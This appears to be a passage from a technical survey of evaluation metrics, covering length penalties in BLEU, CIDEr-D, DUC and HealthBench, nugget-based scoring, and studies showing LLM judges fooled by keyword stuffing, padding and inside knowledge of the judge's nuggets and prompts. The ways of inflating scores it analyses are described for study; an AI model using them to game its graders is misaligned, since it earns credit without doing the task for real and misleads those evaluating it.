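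In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on passages of 100 random words. They inserted the query at a random point, either whole or one word at a time. Every passage was gibberish, so the correct label was always 0. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the passages containing the whole query as perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often when the query words were scattered, and also when the query was whole but the prompt asked for an explanation or step-by-step scoring. The newer GPT-4o mostly avoided the mistake.

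Making the gibberish longer, up to 400 words, had no consistent effect across models, though GPT-4 tended to make more mistakes. Real passages on the wrong subject were harder for all the models. GPT-4 mislabelled them more often than the gibberish, but with the basic prompt it usually gave them only a 1.

With the basic prompt, the judge agreed well with human labels on average but was still much easier to fool. Alaofi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge with stuffed passages as well as measuring how often it agrees with people.

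Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested the effects of length and keywords separately on the relevance labels given by four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To test length, they had another model shorten or expand passages without changing the meaning. Shortening consistently lowered the labels. Expanding raised the labels of passages that had started low, but sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. These judges seem to have penalized short passages more than they rewarded long ones.

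For keywords, they took passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant and put one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- An answer that avoids the query's words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives.
- A sentence that mentions "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together.
- The query itself.

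Most models gave passages with the real answer a 1 or a 2. Gemma scored passages with a sentence that merely mentioned the keywords about as high as those with the answer, and it gave most passages with the bare query a 3. Qwen mostly gave the keyword sentence a 0, and both Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the query. Judges therefore vary a lot in how susceptible they are to keyword stuffing. A length penalty would do little to correct a susceptible judge, since three words were enough to raise Gemma's scores from the bottom of the scale to the top.

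## How do brevity and length penalties work?

A system can raise its precision by writing only the few words it is most confident in, and its recall by writing more. A precision metric therefore needs a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of texts that are too short, while a recall metric needs a length penalty, which lowers the score of texts that are too long.

People often use "brevity penalty" for penalties on short text and penalties on long text alike. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, describes BLEU as penalizing translations whose length differs significantly from the references, although its penalty applies only to short ones. In the 2002 summarization contest, "brevity" earned points. The formula is worth checking because a penalty on short answers makes a recall-based metric favor long ones even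 more.

### Cutting every summary at the same point

The simplest correction is to ignore everything past a fixed length. DUC, the summarization contest, did this in 2004. According to *DUC 2004*, a description of the contest by NIST, the US standards institute, the organizers cut very short summaries at 75 bytes and short ones at 665. They took these limits from the previous year's human-written summaries. They gave no bonus for brevity because they had in mind an application with a fixed amount of space, where text beyond the limit is useless and a shorter summary wastes room. The ROUGE settings listed in *An Introduction to DUC-2004* (2004) cut the human references at the same limits. The 2005 contest had the same rule with a limit of 250 words, according to NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*.

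This rule doesn't penalize words within the limit and gives no credit for words beyond it, so a system scores best by filling the limit exactly, starting with the content most likely to earn credit.

In the storm example, cutting the twenty-word list (B) to ten words, the length of the reference, lowers its recall from 0.90 to 0.40, below the six-word sentence (A) at 0.50.

That result depends on word order, because B would keep its 0.90 if its nine matching words came first. It also depends on the exact limit. The first eleven words of the list exactly fill the contest's 75 bytes, and the eleventh, "power", is a fifth match, so the list ties with the sentence at 0.50.

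DUC had earlier tried a bonus for short summaries. Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, give the formula:

length-adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Coverage is the human assessors' version of recall. Brevity is the unused share of the target length, so a 60-word summary with a target of 100 words has a brevity of 0.40. At or above the target, brevity is zero. With a 100-word target, leaving out a word adds a third of a point to the score on a 100-point scale, while losing a point of coverage subtracts two-thirds of a point, so leaving out a word raises the score only if the word contributes less than half a point of coverage.

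Taken literally, the formula gives an empty summary a score of 0.33, the same as a full-length summary that covers half the reference. Few systems covered that much. Assessors found no content from 62% of the reference units in the system summaries, so average coverage was at most 0.38. Over and Liggett still judged that the adjustment worked, in that it rewarded shorter summaries, and noted that the right bonus size depends on the application.

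The adjustment could erase real differences in content. *MEAD ReDUCs* (Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2003) reproduces results from the 2003 contest, which rewarded summaries below the target length and penalized those above it. On one task, a system that averaged 3.5 sentences had a coverage of 0.28, and another that averaged 2.0 sentences had 0.22. After the adjustment, they scored 0.179 and 0.178. NIST dropped the bonus the following year.

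### BLEU's penalty for short translations

BLEU, the translation metric, has the opposite problem from ROUGE, because very short outputs can get high precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that consists only of the words "of the", where the references are 16 to 18 words long. Both words and the pair appear in a reference, so single-word and bigram precision are perfect.

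Their solution is to multiply the precision score by a factor that depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the reference, r:

- 1 if c is greater than r
- exp(1 − r/c) if c is less than or equal to r

The factor is 1 when the lengths are equal and falls faster and faster as the output gets shorter:

| Output length as a share of the reference | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 1 |
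| 90% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 67% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.05 |

For the two-word output "of the" and a closest reference of 16 words, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by exp(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009. Papineni (2002) compares the penalty to a cheating detector in a companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation*.

Papineni and colleagues did not apply the brevity penalty to long outputs because every unmatched word already lowers precision. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, describe the penalty as a stand-in for recall. The ratio c/r is what recall would be if every word in the output counted as a match.

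Since the factor looks only at length, a system can satisfy it with any words at all. Take single-word precision M/c, where M is the number of matches. The score is then

(M/c) × exp(1 − r/c).

If M stays the same and c grows, this expression rises until c equals r, so adding a word that matches nothing improves the score of any text shorter than the reference. The storm sentence, for example, has a precision of 5/6 and a factor of exp(1 − 10/6) = 0.51, for a score of 0.43. Adding four meaningless words lowers its precision to 5/10 but raises the factor to 1, for a score of 0.50.

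The list has 20 words, so its factor is 1 and its score is its precision, 0.45. It beats the original sentence because the penalty lowers only the sentence's score. Full BLEU would still correctly rank the sentence above the list, with scores of 0.39 and zero, because it combines precision for sequences of one to four words and the list has no matching two-word sequence.

The mistake is much larger if someone multiplies recall by BLEU's brevity penalty. The sentence's score then drops from 0.50 to 0.26, while the list's score stays at 0.90.

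### The same penalty for long texts

A recall metric needs the opposite factor, one that penalizes long texts. A simple version, made up here for illustration, is 1 for texts up to the length of the reference and exp(1 − c/r) for longer ones. The storm list is twice as long as the reference, so its factor is exp(−1) = 0.37 and its adjusted recall is 0.33. The sentence is shorter than the reference, so its recall stays at 0.50.

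How strongly does this discourage padding? Suppose a text is already at or past the reference length, and the next word has a chance p of matching a reference word not yet covered. Adding the word multiplies expected recall by (M + p)/M and the penalty factor by exp(−1/r). For a reference of more than a few words, exp(−1/r) is close to 1 − 1/r, and the score rises on average if

p > M/r,

which is the current recall. At a recall of 0.40, an extra word pays only if its chance of matching is above 40%. Under F1, the bar for a text with an F1 of 0.40 is 20%, so the mirrored factor is about twice as strict. Like F1, though, it is lenient with bad answers. At a recall of 0.10, a word with an 11% chance of matching is still worth adding.

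Nothing penalizes adding words until the answer reaches the reference length, and any added word with some chance of matching raises the expected score. The storm sentence could include four more guesses without a penalty.

### CIDEr-D penalizes both directions

One image captioning metric penalizes both short and long texts. CIDEr compares a caption with many human captions of the same image. It gives more weight to words and phrases that are frequent in those captions and less to ones that appear in captions of all kinds of images. It then compares the weighted counts using cosine similarity. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) notes that this similarity accounts for both precision and recall, so CIDEr might seem not to need a length penalty.

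But cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the words in a caption and not on their number. Writing the same caption twice leaves its single-word score unchanged, and repeating only the safest words can raise it. *CIDEr* (2014) reports that the basic metric sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated such words. The paper therefore proposes a modified version, CIDEr-D, which multiplies the similarity to each reference by

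exp(−(c − r)² / 2σ²), with σ = 6.

This length penalty follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the length of the reference. A caption one word too long or too short keeps 99% of its score, one six words off keeps 61%, and one twelve words off keeps 14%. The curve is steepest at six words off and flattens further out because little of the score remains.

The length factor made it possible to raise a score by writing a short caption and then repeating the words most likely to match until the length was right. To prevent this, CIDEr-D clips repeated words and phrases, as BLEU does. Clipping removes the benefit of repetition but doesn't stop padding with different words. CIDEr-D ranks captions much as the original CIDEr does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It became the version used on the evaluation server for COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs.

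The storm sentence is four words shorter than its reference and the list is ten words longer, so their factors are 0.80 and 0.25. CIDEr-D does not itself measure recall, but applying these factors to recall gives 0.40 for the sentence and 0.22 for the list. The sentence scores higher, but it loses a fifth of its score for being concise. A precision metric may need that deduction, but recall has already halved the sentence's score for the content it leaves out, so the factor penalizes the same omission twice.

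A σ of six words suits captions, which average 8.8 and 10.6 words in the two collections in *CIDEr*. It is very harsh on longer texts. A 110-word text with a 100-word reference would keep only 25% of its score, the same as a 20-word text with a 10-word reference. *CIDEr-R* (2021) replaces the denominator with the square of the reference's length, which makes the tolerance proportional to that length. The 110-word text then keeps 99% of its score, and the 20-word text keeps 37%. *CIDEr-R* also penalizes repetition separately and combines the two penalties in a weighted geometric average.

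### Multiplying, subtracting, and adding limits

BLEU and CIDEr-D multiply the score by a factor. The alternative is to subtract points for length, for example

adjusted score = recall − λ × (number of words over the target),

where λ is the price of one extra word. HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers to health questions, uses a linear deduction of this kind.

A penalty factor takes more points from a good answer than from a bad one of the same length. At twice the reference length, the mirrored factor removes about 57 points on a 100-point scale from a text with a recall of 0.90, and about 13 from a text with a recall of 0.20. A subtractive penalty removes the same number from both, so bad long answers can end up below zero. The penalties also differ in when an extra word raises the score. A word with probability p of adding a match adds p/r to recall on average, so under a subtractive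 penalty it raises the expected score if p is above λ × r. With a ten-word reference and λ = 0.05, this threshold is 50% for every answer, however good or bad.

Penalties that multiply a score and penalties that are subtracted from it are more alike than they look. Papineni and colleagues point out that BLEU is easier to read in logarithms. For an output shorter than the reference, the brevity factor then becomes a deduction of r/c − 1 from the average log precision, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. An output half as long as the reference loses 1.

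Designers can also add a free zone (a range of lengths with no penalty) or a cap on the total deduction. Both limit the harm that a badly chosen target does to good answers, but they also weaken the incentive to be concise. The storm list is ten words over the target, so at λ = 0.05 its score drops from 0.90 to 0.40, below the sentence's score. If the first five extra words carry no penalty, the list scores 0.65, and if the deduction is instead capped at 0.30, it scores 0.60. Either change puts the list back above the sentence.

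Training or tuning a system on such a score encourages it to fill the free zone, where extra words can add matches without any penalty. A cap creates the same incentive for very long answers. The list reaches the 0.30 cap at 16 words and could then grow to 200 words without a larger penalty. A capped penalty makes sense if the worst likely answers are only somewhat too long, but it gives little protection against deliberate padding.

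The table shows the storm example scored under each of these designs, with a target length of ten words. The row for the 2002 contest uses single-word recall instead of the assessors' coverage judgments.

| Design | A: sentence | B: list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall after a cut at ten words | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2002 contest: 2/3 recall + 1/3 brevity | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Single-word precision × BLEU's factor | 0.43 | 0.45 |
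| Recall × BLEU's factor | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Recall × mirrored factor | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Recall × CIDEr-D's length factor | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Recall × CIDEr-R's length factor | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Recall − 0.05 per extra word | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same, with five extra words free | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| The same, capped at 0.30 with no free zone | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The 2002 formula fails here because it doesn't penalize text for exceeding the target length. It was meant for summaries that already had a length limit. If the list is first cut to ten words, its score drops to 0.27.

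### Target length

Every length penalty needs a target length, usually that of the reference. Sun and colleagues considered a two-sided penalty for summaries but rejected it because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length, which they call a fairly strong assumption. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred different summary lengths depending on what information they wanted. Instead of using the penalty, they divided each summary's score by the score of random sentences.

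When references differ in length, such as 12 and 17 words, the penalty also needs a rule for which length to use. Chiang and colleagues compare three options for BLEU, and each has an odd consequence.

- With the closest length, BLEU's original rule, a 15-word translation is compared with the 17-word reference and keeps 88% of its score. Deleting one word makes the 12-word reference the closest, and the penalty disappears.
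- With the shortest length, neither version is penalized. This is the most tolerant rule for short translations, and it becomes more tolerant as references are added.
- With the average length, 14.5 words, a translation identical to the 12-word reference keeps only 81%.

For a penalty on long texts, the shortest length would be the strictest rule instead.

A fixed target length avoids these problems, but the choice of length is itself arbitrary. DUC tried targets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words in its first two years. According to *DUC in context*, a review of the contests, scores generally dropped at shorter targets, but the systems' relative performance changed little. This suggests that the choice may matter little for comparing systems, at least when the target is announced in advance. Over and Liggett add that shorter targets made the results noisier, so it was harder to tell whether two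 systems really differed.

### Slope

The slope of the penalty sets how much content an extra word must add to offset the penalty for its length. None of these papers derives the slope from what readers want. The 2002 contest's weights of two-thirds and one-third, BLEU's exponential penalty and CIDEr-D's standard deviation of six words are all choices that seemed reasonable for the task.

How a penalty treats small length differences matters as well as its overall severity. BLEU's penalty starts as soon as a translation is shorter than the reference, and at first it removes about 1% of the score for each 1% of missing length. Doddington changed this in the NIST version of the metric so that small variations in length would have less effect. The NIST penalty is gentler than BLEU's for small differences but harsher for large ones. When a translation is two-thirds as long as the average reference,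 the NIST factor is 0.5 and BLEU's is 0.61. CIDEr-D's penalty also has little effect when the length difference is small. This seems sensible where good answers vary by a few words, though a system can add a few words to gain matches with almost no penalty.

### Unit

Systems can economize on whatever unit a length limit counts. A limit in bytes favors short words, as with the chain of frequent word pairs. DUC's 2005 limit counted anything between two spaces as a word, so a system could have made several words count as one by joining them with hyphens. A limit in sentences would favor long sentences.

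### Each answer or the average

A penalty can apply to each answer separately or to the total length of all answers in a test. BLEU uses the total because Papineni and colleagues wanted to let individual sentences vary in length. A sentence-by-sentence penalty penalizes short sentences too heavily: one missing word lowers the score of a five-word sentence by 22%, but that of a twenty-word sentence by only 5%.

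A drawback of BLEU's brevity penalty is that a long output can make up for a short one, because the penalty compares total lengths. Suppose two references have ten words each, and the outputs have 18 and 2 words. The references and the outputs both total 20 words, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty, although one output is nearly twice as long as its reference and the other is almost empty.

Chiang and colleagues observed this when translating news and weblogs from Arabic. They compared separate systems for each genre with one general system for both. Each specialized system scored higher on its own genre, yet the general system scored a full BLEU point higher on the combined test. Its news translations were long enough to offset its short weblog translations, for which the references were wordier. In another experiment, a system allowed to skip whole sentences left out 8 to 10% of the input,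 and its BLEU score did not fall significantly.

Their remedy is to cap each output's length at that of its reference before adding up the lengths. In the example with 18 and 2 words, the total becomes 10 + 2 = 12 out of 20, and the factor drops from 1 to 0.51. This stricter version put the specialized systems slightly ahead on the combined test too, and it severely penalized skipping sentences. Average agreement with human judgments rose from 67.1 to 71.9 on a 100-point scale.

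A penalty on long answers has the same problem in reverse, since a chatbot could offset rambling answers with one-line replies. If the penalty rises by a fixed amount for each word above the target and falls by the same amount for each word below it, penalizing each answer gives the same overall result as penalizing the average length. The results can differ if short answers get no credit for being under the target. With a target of ten words, answers of 5 and 15 words average ten, so a penalty on the average is zero, while penalizing each answer separately counts five extra words for the second.

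## Do judges that check for facts instead of words have the same weakness?

A judge that checks for facts should give no credit to a list of words. The ten-word storm report states two facts, that the storm killed twenty people and that thousands lost power. The twenty-word list (B) has nearly all of the report's vocabulary but states neither fact, so its recall drops from 0.90 to zero. The six-word sentence (A) reports the deaths and scores 0.50. A 600-word article that mentions both facts scores 1.0, and so does a 6,000-word one. Recall based on facts therefore still favors answers that include more, and it doesn't penalize extra length.

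### The TREC definition questions

Evaluators had met this problem by 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of contests run by NIST, included questions that call for a collection of facts, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the pilot study for the method used to score the answers.

An assessor read all the systems' answers and listed the relevant facts, called nuggets. Each had to be small enough that the assessor could decide yes or no whether an answer contained it. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition must include. The others, now usually called "okay", were welcome but optional. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets covered his acting career, his accident and his treatment, while his autobiography was optional.

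Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contained. Voorhees ruled out using it alone, because a system could return the entire document collection and get a perfect score. But calculating precision requires counting all the facts in an answer, which assessors found unworkable. For instance, it isn't clear how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

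The pilot therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget found, vital or okay, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision was 1 for an answer within its total allowance. For a longer one it was

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length,

which simplifies to allowance / length. An F-beta score with β = 5 then combined precision and recall. Voorhees calls the value 5 arbitrary, though it reflects the assessors' emphasis on content and the crudeness of the length measure.

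To see how little length costs under this formula, take an answer that is over its allowance and contains only vital nuggets. If it has n of the V vital nuggets on the list, the score simplifies to

F = (1 + β²) × n / (β² × V + length / 100).

With five vital nuggets and β = 5, the first term of the denominator is 125. Another 1,000 characters add only 10 to it.

Suppose a short answer has three of the five vital nuggets in 500 characters, and a long one has four in 4,000. The short answer's precision and recall are both 0.60, so it scores 0.60 at any β. The long answer's recall is 0.80, but its precision is 0.10. The last column shows how much text the short answer could add to gain one more vital nugget without lowering its score.

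| β | Short answer | Long answer | Characters worth adding for one vital nugget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 4,333 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1,667 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 333 |

At β = 5 the long answer scores higher, although it uses 3,500 more characters to add one fact. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives the same formula with β = 3, which would put the short answer ahead. Even at β = 3, a system could write about 1,600 characters to gain one vital nugget and still score slightly higher.

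Okay nuggets don't count toward recall, but they extend the length allowance, so they can raise the score of an answer that is already too long, even though they were supposed to have no effect on it. The long answer above has a precision of 0.10, so adding a passage with one okay nugget raises its precision if the passage is shorter than 1,000 characters.

### A long list of sentences comes fourth

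This leniency mattered in practice in the 2003 contest. BBN Technologies, a research company, submitted an extra run as a baseline. For each question, the baseline copied sentences that mentioned the person or thing asked about from the top 1,000 documents, skipping those that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped at about 4,000 characters. Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel report in *TREC2003 QA at BBN* that it scored 0.49 and beat every run in the contest except BBN's own three, which scored 0.52 to 0.56. They suggest that either the technology was immature or β = 5 favored recall so heavily that long answers "fooled" the score.

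The evidence suggests that the weakness comes mostly from β, the weight given to recall. In *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004) compared their system with BBN's best run. BBN's run scored 0.555 with answers averaging 2,059 characters, while theirs scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620. When they recalculated the scores at β = 1, the two systems were almost level, and theirs clearly beat the baseline. BBN's own analysis also found that perfect precision would have raised its best score only to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

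Hildebrandt and colleagues don't conclude that β = 1 is correct. They note that a student writing a term paper may want everything, while someone reading on a small device wants little. The ranking also depended on β in Voorhees's pilot. A system whose answers averaged 165 characters came fourth of eight at β = 5 and first at lower values. The system with the longest answers, which averaged 1,237 characters, fell from sixth to last.

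Comparing meanings also made the scores less consistent. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted the same answers three times, and their answer about Alger Hiss scored 0.671 once and zero twice. Assessors could also be strict about wording, and rejected "New York civil rights activist" as a match for "Harlem civil rights leader". True facts that weren't on the list, such as the skier Alberto Tomba being Italian, counted as excess length.

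### Automated nugget scoring drops the length term

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) presents AutoNuggetizer, which uses language models instead of an assessor for both steps of the 2003 method. One model grades documents for relevance, and another extracts nuggets from the relevant ones and labels them vital or okay. A model then marks each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by each answer.

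The automated version kept the nuggets but not the character allowance. Łajewska, Kostric and colleagues (2025), in *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG*, give the formula for its strict vital score:

strict vital score = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets.

Partial support gets no credit, so vague mentions are less likely to raise the score. Another version of the score also counts okay nuggets, with equal weight. Both versions measure only recall, so nothing restrains length except any limit the contest sets.

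TREC now uses nuggets to score retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. Answers were limited to 400 words in 2025, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The paper also includes a prompt for grading retrieved passages from 0 to 4, with one point deducted for some irrelevant information and two for a lot. The strict nugget scores for written answers have no such deduction.

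A longer answer scores higher only if its additional facts are on the list. In another RAG contest, AutoNuggetizer took its nuggets from two documents per question. Łajewska and colleagues found that some answers well supported by other documents scored low because the list didn't include their facts. High scores went mainly to answers that happened to match the list exactly.

### Length and coverage at TREC RAG 2026

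In 2026 the limit rose to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the Spearman's rank correlation between length and coverage among answers to the same question. This is 1 if longer answers always have higher coverage and around 0 if length makes no difference. The average was 0.42 in a first batch of 17 questions, for which people wrote the nuggets (the list of expected content), and 0.72 in a second batch of 25 questions, for which the nuggets were generated automatically.

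Zendel and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that length causes higher coverage, because the systems that wrote longer answers also differed in design. But they say that the fully automated evaluation may favor longer responses and doesn't penalize verbosity. The rise from 0.42 to 0.72 is hard to attribute to automation, because the two batches had different questions.

The table shows the vital scores of their seven runs and of one run from another team, DM-Lab (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*). A language model checked the answers in all three columns, so the columns differ in who wrote the lists, and the batches also differ in their questions.

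| Run | Average words | Batch 1, human list | Batch 2, human nuggets | Batch 2, automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-Lab | 996 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| sol-research-first | 937 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| sol-default | 883 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| brief-base | 830 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| owa-glm5 | 754 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| facets | 613 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
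| facetrag | 389 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The four runs that averaged between 830 and 937 words all used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the answers, and their scores did not differ significantly on any measure. The shorter runs used other models, and in the team's tests before the contest, changing the writing model lowered quality more than any other change. At least part of the correlation therefore probably arises because better models wrote longer answers.

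DM-Lab's run shows that filling the length limit doesn't guarantee high nugget recall. Its answers were the longest in the table, yet they covered no more of the human-written nuggets than facetrag's, which were less than half as long, and they scored lower on the automatic nuggets. Irankhah and colleagues observe that nuggets "reward factual density". Their system extracted single claims and turned each into a sentence, which they say could produce a list of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis. Nugget recall does not penalize these flaws, so the low coverage means that the system chose the wrong facts.

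Human readers didn't always prefer the answers with more coverage. The organizers had people compare sol-research-first and owa-glm5 with other runs. In the first batch, assessors favored owa-glm5 on 13 of 17 questions, even though it had lower coverage and its answers were about 150 words shorter. On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a quarter of the vital items and sol-research-first covered three quarters, but owa-glm5 won 13 of its 14 comparisons and sol-research-first won only six.

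Shortness alone doesn't seem to explain the preference, which was no stronger on questions with a larger length gap. In the second batch, where assessors first wrote their own nuggets, the preference reversed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Writing nuggets first may lead people to value coverage more, but the questions had also changed, so these results can't settle whether it does.

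### Nugget density

One way to restore precision is to divide the number of nuggets in an answer by the number of sentences. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this nugget density and reports it alongside recall.

Suppose a list has 15 nuggets and a report covers nine of them in 12 sentences. Its recall is 0.60 and its density is 0.75. If it adds 18 sentences that cover three more nuggets, recall rises to 0.80 and density falls to 0.40. Readers can see the padding by comparing the two numbers, but someone still has to decide how much lost density a gain in recall is worth. Density alone would rank a one-sentence report that covers one nugget above both versions, because its density is 1.0.

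Systems can also raise density by writing longer sentences. In the first batch of TREC RAG 2026, sol-research-first averaged 951 words per answer and 35 words per sentence, or about 27 sentences per answer. owa-glm5 averaged 805 words per answer and 22 per sentence, or about 37 sentences. If their answers contained the same number of nuggets, density would rank sol-research-first higher even though its answers are longer.

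### Knowing the list or the judge's prompt

Density also can't detect when a system has advance information about which facts the judge will look for. Dietz and colleagues tested this with Crucible, a system that writes its own list of nuggets and then searches documents for sentences that cover them. The test had 19 report requests, each with 10 to 20 nuggets that people wrote without help from a language model. A language model checked the reports.

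When Crucible was given the judge's actual nuggets instead of its own guesses, its recall rose by 44% to 59%. When it also used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would earn no credit, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on recall, density, the share of relevant sentences, and citation support, which left almost no padding for a length penalty to penalize.

This resembles Mu and Lim's program, which predicted the words of a reference summary, but Crucible produces readable, cited sentences. It is unclear whether its reports were better. The research team compared an ordinary Crucible report with one written with inside knowledge and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, but a single pair of reports is weak evidence either way.

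The judge's prompts were less valuable than its nuggets. Filtering sentences with the prompts raised density by 11% to 140%, depending on the version and length of the report, but usually lowered recall, since a filter can only remove text. In a 2025 TREC contest with an automatic judge, filtering with that judge's prompt also raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. The team's various approaches then all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. When people checked the citations in a related contest, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

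Having the exact list is an extreme case, but systems can try to guess it. Most of Zendel and colleagues' systems plan before they write, and several use a separate model to list up to eight requirements for a good answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) announces a future task that will measure this skill. Systems will submit questions that a report should answer, and assessors will match them to the nuggets.

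Writing a good answer involves guessing what it should contain, so better guesses can deserve a higher score. Guessing becomes a problem when it targets the judge's habits instead of the reader's needs, which is more likely when similar language models write both the answer and the nuggets.

### Counting true facts

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores long answers without a list of expected facts. It breaks an answer into small claims and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims the source supports, which is a form of precision.

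FActScore has the opposite weakness from nugget recall. An answer that makes only one claim scores 100% if that claim is true, so the metric needs a brevity penalty, as BLEU does. With BLEU's formula and a target of ten claims, an answer with five claims, all true, would keep 37% of its score. The penalty would not affect answers with ten or more claims.

F1@K, from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, adds a kind of recall instead. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, describe K as the number of supported facts at which an answer reaches full recall. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, then

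precision = S / T, and recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its score is 2S / (T + K) while S is below K. The rule for extra words therefore applies to claims as well, so adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score.

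Language models usually exceed that threshold. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, sources supported about 83% of the claims in answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For a model with that record, writing more claims almost always raises the score until the answer has K true ones. The claims only have to be true, since there is no list of which ones matter.

Once an answer has K true claims, recall stops rising, but precision can still improve. Suppose K is 40 and 40 of an answer's 50 claims are true. Its precision is 0.80 and its F1@K is 0.89. Adding 50 trivial but true claims raises precision to 0.90 and F1@K to 0.95. The answer still contains the same ten errors, but they make up a smaller share of its claims.

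This works only if the added claims are more accurate than the rest. Wanner and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhao and colleagues that found lower factual quality in longer responses, so models that simply keep writing may lose precision. A system that deliberately picks easy claims could avoid that loss.

### Weighting facts by importance

A long answer can hide important errors for the same reason. Wanner and colleagues tested this with 6,733 questions, some with a single answer and others open-ended, such as a request for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then rewrote the paragraph twice, once removing the most important information and once falsifying it.

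Wanner and colleagues compared ordinary scores with scores that count only the items a language model labeled vital. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for questions with a single answer.

| Score | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Nugget recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
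| Recall of vital nuggets | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

FActScore barely changed when the answer to the question was missing, and fell by only six points when that answer was wrong. Precision in the falsified answers was around 60% near the start, where the key error usually was, but rose as true background claims accumulated. Counting only vital claims increased the drop from six points to 24. No form of precision detected omissions, so finding them required recall. The drop in recall somewhat overstates how well recall detects a single missing fact, because the edited answers had about five fewer claims than the originals.

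A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong. It flagged 90% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but also 45% of the originals, so it isn't a reliable test of an individual answer.

Importance weighting reduces what a verbose answer can gain from trivia. True background claims no longer hide an error in a vital one, and okay nuggets no longer add to recall. But recall of vital nuggets still doesn't penalize length, and it is least selective on broad questions: the language model labeled an average of ten nuggets as vital when a question was open-ended, compared with three when it had a single answer. Wanner and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. An answer that includes all three is more likely to cover whatever the model labeled as vital.

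## How does HealthBench deduct points for length?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. A grading model checks each answer against criteria that doctors wrote for that question, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a length correction along with a follow-up test, HealthBench Professional. Answers now lose points for every character over 2,000 and gain points for every character under it, which is enough to change which model ranks first.

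### Points for meeting doctors' criteria

The original test has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create them. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth between −10 and +10 points. There are 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. An answer might gain points for asking how old a sick child is, for example, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose.

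The score for one answer is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose the positive criteria for a question add up to 40 points. An answer that meets 26 points' worth of them but makes an error worth −6 scores (26 − 6) / 40 = 0.50, or 50 on a 100-point scale.

HealthBench scoring is a weighted form of recall, except that added text can lower the score if it contains an error the rubric penalizes. An accurate but unnecessary paragraph doesn't lower the score unless one of the criteria penalizes it.

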